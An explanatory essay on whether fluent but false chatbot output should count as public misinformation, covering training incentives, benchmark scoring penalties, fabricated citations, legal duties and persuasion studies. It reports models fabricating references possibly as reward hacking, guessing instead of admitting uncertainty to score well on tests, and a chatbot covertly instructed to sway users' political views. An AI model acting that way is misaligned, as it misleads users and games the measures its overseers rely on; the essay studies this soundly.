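# Whether fluent but false language model output should be treated as a misinformation risk for the public

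## How language models produce fluent falsehoods, and what counts as misinformation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now ask them questions they used to type into a search engine. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads like a true one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied "I don't know".

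Engineers and journalists mostly call an untrue statement that a language model presents as fact a "hallucination." A more neutral term is "false output." Researchers disagree about whether false output counts as misinformation, given that nobody meant to deceive, and about whether the word "hallucination" misleads the public about what has happened. Both disagreements depend in part on how the falsehoods arise.

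### From predicted words to finished answers

In the first stage of building a language model, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand, as Johnson and Hyland-Wood explain in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). After each prediction, training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To write an answer, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

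This procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains that large models learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because these follow rules that recur millions of times. A stranger's birthday follows no rule. If the date is missing from the training text, the model can still produce a well-formed date, because the form of dates is a pattern. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call current models "fluent by default" because nearly everything they produce sounds plausible, which makes plausibility useless for telling true from false.

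A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a crude checker that counts a statement as valid when its probability exceeds some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice that checker's error rate. The proof assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model is calibrated, which here means that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The checker makes many errors on facts that follow no pattern, so the model must too. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

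That result covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. In one common method, people compare answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This helps with some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. But a rater who does not look anything up can judge an answer only by how it looks, and *I-CALM (2026)* cites findings that training on human ratings can amplify overconfident language.

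*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether training teaches language models to produce answers that look sourced. Naboulsi built a scoring program that saw only surface features of citations, not whether the cited work existed. The program rewarded the number of citations, and it gave the higher score to models that had been through later training 86% of the time. In a separate experiment, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the models with later training, while the three original models without it fabricated less. This suggests that training had the suspected effect, but Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was following the instruction to cite would behave the same way, and the study did not vary the reward during training.

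Another method uses questions that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test. Here the reward does depend on being right, but usually on nothing else, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, warn that this can encourage guessing. *CalibraRL* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone scores hesitant and confident wrong answers the same, so it gives the model no reason to sound less sure when an answer is shaky. The method is also hard to apply to most of what people ask a chatbot, because those questions have no answer key.

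Many chatbots also search the web while answering. The system adds the documents it finds to the model's input, and the model predicts an answer from all of that text. Studies have repeatedly found that this reduces false output, but errors still occur because the documents may be wrong or irrelevant and the model is still predicting its answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Models can also be overconfident when they use retrieved documents. In the *CalibraRL* tests of such models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 32 percentage points, and many wrong answers came with confidence above 80%.

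### How an invented reference comes about

Made-up references show the process well, because anyone can check afterwards whether the work exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review (2026)* analyses 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and gives as an example the title "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", in a journal called the "International Journal of Financial Technology". Suppose a writer asks a chatbot without web search for a source on that subject. The model could arrive at such a reference like this:

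1. The request makes a citation the likely next thing, and citations begin with a surname. Surnames that often occur near the topic in the training text get the highest probabilities. The first one may well belong to a real researcher in the field.
2. More names follow, each plausible next to the last. Many combinations would fit the pattern, and only a few correspond to teams that ever wrote a paper together.
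3. The title combines words from the request with the habits of the genre. "Leveraging" is a common way to open a title in this field.
4. The journal name follows the way such journals are named, and the year falls in the range when people were writing about the topic.
5. Last comes a digital object identifier, the code that should lead to the article. Its opening digits identify a publisher and are easy to predict. The rest is close to arbitrary, so the model produces something of the right shape.

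Each word the program generates becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next, so the parts fit together well. The program doesn't look up at any step whether the combination exists.

The errors researchers find fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to fill in references missing from biomedical passages. Among the references that pointed to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the coauthors. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but the identifier it supplied led to a paper on orthodontics.

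A finished reference does not show how it was produced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors? (2026)* notes that a person citing from memory, or faulty reference software, could produce some of the same mixtures. The theorem about one-off facts also explains this case poorly. Published work tends to appear many times, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few references should count as one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest a different cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

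### Why tests that count only right answers reward guessing

A model could avoid much of this by answering "I don't know". Some models now do so often, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the test by Topaz and colleagues. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is not the norm by comparing models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student should never leave a blank, even when any specific answer is unlikely to be right. Answering "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Developers compare their models on public tests, most of which are marked this way. Of ten influential tests the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

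The remedy they propose is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it is better to decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is better to answer. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. If t = 0, there is no penalty for a mistake, so the expected score is p, and any answer with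 a nonzero chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

Changing the marking scheme can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows their scores under three different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
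|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A program that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The penalised scores are somewhat unfair to both models, since neither was told about a penalty. But telling models the penalty does not fully solve the problem. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt, four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, yet at a penalty of 3 all four still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

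The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the link between tests and the behaviour of real chatbots is less certain. OpenAI grants that tests do not directly cause false output. They affect it through developers, who consider the scores when choosing data, methods and finished models. To examine that link, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the safer version would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When one point was deducted for each mistake, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The experiment shows that developers face a bad incentive, but not how much of today's false output results from it. Some researchers have since put the penalty into training itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets (2026)* describes a reward that is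 positive for a right answer, neutral for declining and negative for a wrong one.

Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a search fails to settle the question, a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing.

### Error, misinformation and disinformation

False output can arise without anyone lying. Whether it is misinformation depends on the definition. Shao defines misinformation broadly as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether the cause is ignorance, an honest mistake or deliberate deception. Disinformation is the part of it that someone spreads in order to deceive. Shao's definition of misinformation includes plain errors, which are false statements that result from a mistake, so a language model's output can qualify even if the model merely got something wrong. Narrower definitions require a person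 with a motive and therefore exclude plain errors.

Whether Google's summary about bees counts as misinformation depends on the definition. Suppose a reader comes away from it believing that tiny bees power computers. Under a definition by effect, the summary is misinformation because it was presented as information and gave the reader a false belief. The same would be true if a hoaxer had typed it. Under a definition by intent, it is a plain error, because its source was an April Fool's Day joke and Google did not set out to mislead anybody. If a prankster had planted the page in the hope that Google would repeat it as fact, the definition by intent would make the same summary part of a disinformation campaign, even though the wording and the reader's belief would be unchanged.

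Taken literally, Shao's definition depends on content, so it would cover the summary even if no reader believed it. Someone who instead defines misinformation by its effect needs evidence that people believe false answers before using the word.

### Classing false output and naming it

Whether false output is classed as misinformation or as a product fault mainly affects who should deal with it. Misinformation would most obviously fall to fact-checkers, media literacy teachers and those who write the rules for online platforms, and a product fault to engineers, testers and perhaps the courts. The choice of name matters for a different reason, because a word such as "hallucination" may lead people to picture a mind that sees things, and so to misjudge the machine.

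The name given to these falsehoods does not determine whether they count as misinformation. Shao calls them "AI hallucinations" and classifies them as misinformation. Kalai and colleagues use the same word, while noting that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", and treat the problem as one of statistics and badly designed tests. Even specialists do not agree on what the word means. Kim and colleagues examined 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A popular alternative is "confabulation", a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material and no intent to deceive. This term rules out disinformation, which requires intent to deceive, but leaves open whether a confabulated answer that thousands of people read is misinformation.

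## The case for treating false output as misinformation

People who class false output as misinformation focus on its effect on the reader. Someone who believes a false answer about a medicine is in the same danger whether a liar, a careless writer or a language model produced it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a catalogue of risks from the year before ChatGPT came out, takes the same approach. It uses the heading "Misinformation Harms" for cases where a model gives false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intended the falsehood. The harms range from one misinformed person to a loss of shared trust in a community, although the catalogue notes that many false statements do no harm.

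*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) restated the concern after ChatGPT had gained a mass audience. Its eighteen authors, some of them from fact-checking organisations, separate malicious uses of language models from the errors of systems built with good intentions. They count those errors as a public risk because users may act on a wrong answer, share it or quote it. They also warn of a halo effect, in which a person who sees a chatbot do well on one topic expects it to do well on others, including new and urgent ones on which it has little information.

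The classification has since become common. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, puts false output first among the ways AI produces health misinformation, ahead of deepfakes and deliberate manipulation. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a misinformation category for systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". One entry is a warning in the hotel company Hilton's annual report that AI may generate content that looks correct but isn't. The word "misinformation" is the study's label and does not appear in the quoted warning. Wide use of the category does not justify it, so the reasoning behind it still needs to be examined.

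### The argument from effect

None of these authors sets out the case in exactly this form, but most of them rely on something like it:

1. A falsehood does harm when people believe it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.
2. Fluent, assured wording makes people more likely to believe what they read, even when it is false.
3. Language models give such answers to a great many people at very little cost, so even a small share of false answers leaves many people misinformed.

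If all this is true, false output does the harm that makes misinformation a public concern, and it should count as misinformation.

The claims about fluency and scale are empirical, but the claim about intent is mostly a decision about what the word "misinformation" should cover. Existing usage gives that claim some support. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, an experiment on how people detect misinformation, defines the term as information that is inaccurate "either by mistake or by design".

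Leaving intent out of the definition is also practical, because outsiders often cannot establish it. Training text contains honest mistakes, jokes, novels and deliberate lies. Augenstein and colleagues note that disinformation from unreliable websites ends up in the training data of later models. If a chatbot makes a false claim about a vaccine, its user cannot tell whether the claim came from a propagandist or a confused blogger, or whether the model assembled it from fragments. A definition based on intent would leave the answer unclassified until someone established where the claim came from.

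Some practitioners already work without distinguishing planted falsehoods from unintended errors. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers filter training text, check it against the work of fact-checking organisations such as AfricaCheck, and pass finished answers through a fact-checking service. They worry mainly about planted falsehoods, but fact-checking works the same way on both.

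Supporters are fairly cautious about the evidence on fluency. Augenstein and colleagues cite psychological studies in which fluency affected what people believed, even when claims came from unreliable sources. Garry, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) and the institutionalization of misinformation*, likewise infer from psychological research that the way models deliver text encourages belief. But *New sources of inaccuracy?* calls the persuasiveness of false output "speculative" and asks for studies to test it.

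The number of false beliefs a service produces depends on how much people use it as well as how often it is wrong. If a service answers N factual questions a day, a share f of its answers is false, and readers believe a share b of the false ones, it produces N × f × b false beliefs a day. With invented figures of 100 million questions, 2% false and half of those believed, the total is one million. If developers halve the error rate while use doubles, the total does not change. Nan concedes that newer models have reduced some of the risk and that findings about older ones may overstate it, but the public could still end up with as many false beliefs even if each answer is more likely to be true.

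The total doesn't measure how much harm chatbots add, though, because some of the same people would have ended up with a false belief anyway if they had used a search engine, asked a friend or not asked at all. If chatbots make fewer mistakes than the sources they replace, the public could become better informed even as N × f × b grows. In 2023, Augenstein and colleagues judged search engines more reliable than chatbots because search engines show their sources, but chatbots did not yet routinely search the web and link to what they found.

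Scale might also add to the harm through repetition, but only if the same person sees the same falsehood more than once. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, people tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, apparently whatever the source.

### Falsehoods without a liar

Research on misinformation usually explains falsehoods by human bias, motivated reasoning or deceit. A language model's errors need a different explanation, which Shao's essay *New sources of inaccuracy?* tries to give. Using its broad definition of misinformation, the essay describes how false content can arise when nobody believes it or wants others to believe it.

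The essay borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from risk analysis, in which each stage of a process is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shao's three slices are the data (both training data and documents the system retrieves while answering), the training process, and the checks that come before an answer reaches the user. Google's system produced its summary about microscopic bees by retrieving a joke and treating it as a factual source, and no later check caught the error. Correcting the claim about bees would leave all three holes in place. Flaws in the training process are the hardest to find, because outsiders can sometimes spot bad data or weak checks from a model's answers but can see very little of its training.

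Shao then arranges falsehoods on a ring according to how much control people had over them. Falsehoods that people directly caused, for example by making a deepfake or writing a badly flawed prompt, are at the bottom. So are those caused by developers' well-meant restrictions, such as the historically implausible pictures that image generators produced for the sake of diversity. False output is at the top, where human control is weakest. The boundaries between these positions are gradual, since a vague or leading question can push a model towards an error. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly treats such errors as produced jointly by user and model.

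Developers can have almost no control over which falsehoods a language model produces and still have a good deal of control over how many. They decide how to train the model and which tests to optimise for, and tests that reward guessing encourage more false answers.

The last part of the framework divides the problem into supply and demand. Supply covers everything before an answer appears, from gaps in human knowledge to weak checks. Demand covers what people do with the answer. Individuals may judge it by its tone, groups may pass it on or reject it, and institutions such as fact-checkers have to deal with a claim that has no identifiable author. As an example of a group resisting, Shao mentions an academic journal whose editorial board resigned over errors that AI editing had introduced.

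The essay classifies false output inconsistently. It calls false output "a distinct form of misinformation" in the opening but "technically and conceptually different from misinformation" in the conclusion. These claims contradict each other if "misinformation" means the same thing in both. The essay's argument supports the first claim, because a false answer counts as misinformation under Shao's definition however it came about. The differences that the essay documents, such as the absence of beliefs and motives, separate false output from misinformation *made by people*. The heading of the section on these differences includes the word "human" before "misinformation", but the conclusion leaves it out.

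An earlier version has the same problem. In *Beyond Misinformation*, Shao (2025) calls false output a "distinct category of misinformation" and later warns against treating it "merely as a subset". These statements are consistent if "merely" is stressed, so that false output is a kind of misinformation that needs its own explanation and remedies. Shao also puts more weight on effect in this version, arguing that false output deserves the classification because it looks plausible and can influence what users think. But Shao leaves to future research whether it shapes beliefs as human falsehoods do. The classification therefore follows from the definition alone, and the case for public concern still depends on evidence from elsewhere.

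### Careless speech and a duty of truth

The bees are an easy case because the claim is absurd. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry more about small errors that only an expert would notice. They introduce the term "careless speech" for a model's answer to a factual question when it meets two conditions. An average user would reasonably take the answer as true, and the answer has at least one of these defects:

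- false or invented statements
- sources that represent only one viewpoint
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that are not based on the text they cite
- inaccurate summaries of sources

An answer can be careless speech even if every sentence in it is true, as when an overview of ethics covers only Western philosophers. Other answers are plainly false. When the authors asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, it invented a scandal, though Johnson had never been indicted. It had confused him with Donald Trump, and linked to a news article about both men's troubles.

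On this view, careless speech does immediate harm when a person comes to believe something false, and slower harm as shared knowledge gets worse. Models favour whatever their training text repeats most often, so majority accounts of history crowd out minority ones. Errors can also pass from a model into public sources and from there into the next model.

The paper's example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up English words in a dictionary one at a time, and few readers checked the result. When the authors later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it produced something like English in a funny accent. The example is suggestive, but the original errors were human, and ChatGPT may have picked up bad Scots elsewhere. The paper's claim that models deteriorate when they train on machine-made material rests mainly on experiments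 with images, though the authors expect text to behave similarly. The slow harm is therefore a forecast, and the authors say a full account of it is not yet possible.

The harm from false output would be hard to attribute even if it were well under way. Suppose a student learns a slightly wrong account of a treaty from a chatbot, puts it in an essay and later teaches it to a class. Nobody involved has an injury to report. To win compensation, a claimant would have to prove that the provider was at fault, that the fault caused the answer and that the answer caused the damage. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to environmental harm, where the loss to any one person may be too small to notice.

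For this reason they would place a duty on providers in advance instead of relying on victims to sue. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. They propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would cover both specialised systems and general-purpose models. According to a University of Oxford statement (2024), providers would disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers. They would also have to draw on a range of sources and involve the public in decisions about contested topics, so that no company or government became the sole judge of truth. The duty would cover how a system arrives at its answers and qualifies them, but would not guarantee that each answer is true.

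Enforcement could be difficult. Anyone can check whether an answer has references, but deciding whether its sources are representative takes judgement. The authors accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech.

Wachter and colleagues do not call false output misinformation. They distinguish the two by the degree of falsehood, the lack of intent to misinform and the slowness of the harm. The point about intent is weak, because the European Commission's definition, which they quote, describes misinformation as content that people share "without harmful intent". The other two differences are matters of degree, and some output, such as an invented scandal about a politician, is entirely false. Wachter and colleagues thus support the argument from effect more clearly than the label "misinformation". Their remedy, a duty on the manufacturer, would equally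 suit someone who regards false output as a product fault.

### The objection that chats are private

A critic could accept that false answers do harm but object to calling them misinformation, on the grounds that misinformation circulates. On this view, a chatbot's wrong answer is more like bad advice from a shop assistant than like a false news story, because it goes to one person, who may never repeat it. *Plausibility as Failure* comes close to this view when it describes false output as leading to misinformation once confident but inaccurate statements spread.

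Some false output is public from the start. Google can show an AI summary to anyone who types in the query, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that false output about elections already falls under EU rules when it appears on digital platforms. In ordinary usage, misinformation also includes private statements. The Commission's example is people sharing false information with friends and family in good faith. Fact-checkers also deal with private messages. Augenstein and colleagues describe tiplines that WhatsApp set up with fact-checking organisations so that users could have claims checked.

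Chatbots also differ from shop assistants in scale. A million chatbot users may be talking to one model, which can give many of them the same wrong answer, whereas a million customers get advice from thousands of different assistants. Wachter and colleagues cite research in which models repeatedly recommended the same non-existent software package. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it, even though each programmer received the advice in private. Other errors are less consistent. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots about PGGB, they got three different wrong answers, and no single false belief takes hold when answers vary that much.

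Privacy also makes false claims harder to catch. A false claim on social media attracts attention as it spreads, and a fact-checker may eventually debunk it, but one in a chat never becomes prominent, as Augenstein and colleagues point out, and may be buried among many true ones. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, expects that as debate moves from public places into personalised chats, people will share less common knowledge and become worse at correcting each other. Bailey regards AI systems as part of the public information infrastructure and wants independent audits, with published figures for error rates and how quickly companies fix mistakes.

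This argument is a good reply to the claim that private answers are of no public concern, but it creates a difficulty for those who make it, because fact-checkers cannot debunk an answer that only one person has seen. The usual measures against misinformation become less effective the more private the chats are, so more depends on changing the model.

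## The case for treating false output as a product fault

If fact-checkers can't reach private chats and the remedy is to change the model, the word "misinformation" may add little. Critics of the label see false output as a product fault, like a faulty thermometer or a bug in tax software, because a company offers a product that people use to get correct answers and some of its answers are wrong.

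### A defect with a known maker

A chatbot's false answer comes from a program that a known company built and can alter. A rumour usually has no traceable author, and it changes as people repeat it, so nobody can withdraw it. The chatbot's maker also profits from the product, so it seems fair to make the company pay for testing, repairs and perhaps damages.

Product faults are also easier to measure than rumours. Nobody has a complete list of the rumours in circulation, so the share that a campaign has corrected is unknown. A tester can draw 1,000 factual questions at random from a chatbot's logs and count the false answers. If there are 20, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1.3% and 3.1%. The tester can repeat the exercise on the next version, and a regulator could set a maximum error rate. If the company repairs the fault, every later user benefits.

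Kalai and colleagues come close to treating false output as a product fault when they blame tests that reward guessing. Their theorem implies that a pretrained model is bound to make errors, so those errors are not obviously a defect. But a finished chatbot can answer "I don't know", so its guessing can still be called a fault.

People who favour the misinformation label can accept most of this and still object that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, does more than one job. It gets questions about every subject, so an average error rate can hide a dangerous weakness in one of them. If all the false answers in the example concerned medicines, and medicines made up 5% of the questions, 40% of the answers about medicines would be false. Testers can examine each subject separately, but someone must first judge which subjects matter most, based on the harm that errors could do to the public. People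 also disagree about what counts as an error in history and politics.

Replacing a car's faulty brake removes the danger, but correcting a language model changes only its future answers. People who read the old answer may go on believing it, and they have no particular reason to ask again.

### A word that covers too much

Some critics object that "misinformation" is too broad a word. In its broad sense it already covers lies, rumours and honest mistakes, which call for different responses. If it also covers software errors, an official told to reduce misinformation could reasonably start by exposing liars, circulating corrections or commissioning better software. Statistics also become harder to interpret, because a reported doubling of misinformation could mean that propagandists have become busier or that more people are asking chatbots questions.

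McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, stretch the related word "disinformation" even further. They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study by Brian Wansink, a former food researcher at Cornell University, and described it as peer-reviewed without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. McIntosh and Agrawal use "disinformation tax" for the cost of relying on findings that are false but uncorrected, or that people have yet to unlearn. Their definition does not require an intent to deceive, but someone who took the term literally would look for a propagandist. Making the chatbot check for retractions would be more useful.

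The same case also provides an argument for treating false output as misinformation. Of the paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction, so researchers were passing on the finding as well as ChatGPT. Fixing ChatGPT would not change those citations. Anyone who wants to know why people still believe the finding has to study both sources, and the word "misinformation" is useful because it covers both.

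A broad word also does little harm if people use narrower ones alongside it. The word "fire" covers blazes started by arson, lightning and bad wiring, which firefighters put out in much the same way before investigators look into the cause. "Misinformation" works this way only to the extent that different falsehoods need the same response. Some measures do apply to all of them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who call false chatbot answers misinformation and found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. Readers could use such tools on false claims from any source. But suspending accounts does nothing about a model's errors, and retraining a model does not stop a propagandist who writes his own material. The objection is therefore strongest against laws and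 statistics that use the word without saying which kind of falsehood they mean.

### Whether fears of misinformation are overblown

Some researchers think the public worries too much about misinformation in general. If they are right, classifying false output as misinformation would extend that excessive worry to false output too. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examined fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better made and better tailored to its readers.

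They argue that a greater supply of misinformation would change little because demand limits how much people consume. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, most of it free, and people have limited attention. The average user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they already find what they are looking for.

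On quality, they point out that Photoshop has made convincing fakes possible for decades, yet many producers of misinformation don't bother with them. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Reliable publishers can also use AI, and their content is much more common. To tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content.

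They argue that personalised messages cost more to deliver than to write, and that generative AI does not make delivery cheaper. Targeted political messages have also had small effects, and the models of 2023 held no direct information about their users.

Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), after a year in which nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections. They found that the predicted AI disaster had not happened and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered far more. They also cited a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

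Most of this reasoning concerns people who produce misinformation on purpose. The 2023 article lists accidental falsehoods as a fourth fear but does not examine it in detail, because the errors depend so much on the version of the tool and how people use it. Simon and colleagues expect these tools to mislead people with low online literacy, but they "do not see a clear route" by which good-faith mistakes would spread and become a significant risk to society. The 2025 paper, however, includes voters misinformed by chatbots among the fears it describes as overblown.

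The argument from demand does not apply well to chatbots. Someone who visits a conspiracy website may want what it offers, but someone who asks a chatbot how often to take a pill wants the right answer and can still get a false one. Limited attention offers little protection, because people usually read the reply to a question they have just asked. No one has to pay to reach these users, because they come to the chatbot themselves. The point that chatbots lack information about their users is also out of date, since chatbots now often draw on earlier conversations.

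A propagandist's messages all push in one direction, whereas unplanned errors may point in many directions and partly cancel out. A chatbot also gives true answers in the same fluent prose as false ones, so its effect on public knowledge depends on the balance between the two.

A recent field experiment supports the sceptics on deliberate persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation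 by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the team added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people in the hidden campaign never saw a mention of basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes moved by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks apparently persuade few of the people who see them.

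This is reassuring about a company that might try to steer its users covertly, but less so about ordinary errors. The hidden campaign depended on a suitable moment in the conversation, while a false answer concerns something the user has just asked about. A false answer is in that respect more like the open conversation, which had a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment measured attitudes to a policy, and people may be easier or harder to persuade about plain facts.

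### Whether chatbots leave people better informed

Critics of the misinformation label can also argue that chatbots correct more false beliefs than they create. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue them out of the theory using their own evidence. The rest talked with it about an unrelated topic. The conversations averaged about eight minutes, and everyone rated their belief again afterwards.

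In the figures first published, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In each study the debunking group lost about a fifth of its initial belief. In the first study, 27% of that group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The team contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

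The published figures later needed correction because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud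 in the 2020 US election.

The finding therefore looks sound, but it is weak evidence about everyday use. The researchers chose people with a doubtful belief and told the model to argue against it. A model told to promote a conspiracy theory can also increase belief in it. The experiment shows that a chatbot can inform people when someone sets it up to do so, but most people ask chatbots questions without any such setup.

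Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes their main trial, in which 1,147 people researched two of four political topics using either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. A further trial found no difference when the team told the chatbot to flatter users' existing beliefs or argue for one side. The institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse".

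The claim that the two tools did equally well slightly overstates the evidence. The team decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on its statistical scale as negligible. It estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of chatbots, but the plausible range, from −0.09 to 0.13, extended beyond the negligible band in both directions. Since the overall effect of doing research was 0.26, chatbots could have had a modest disadvantage or a sizeable advantage.

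The trial measured only beliefs about 16 statements chosen beforehand, which is a more serious limitation for the question of false output. If a chatbot correctly told someone that a popular claim about immigration was false, then supported the correction with an invented statistic, the trial would record an improvement but not the new false belief. Fabricated details are hard to anticipate, so a fixed list of statements will probably miss most of them.

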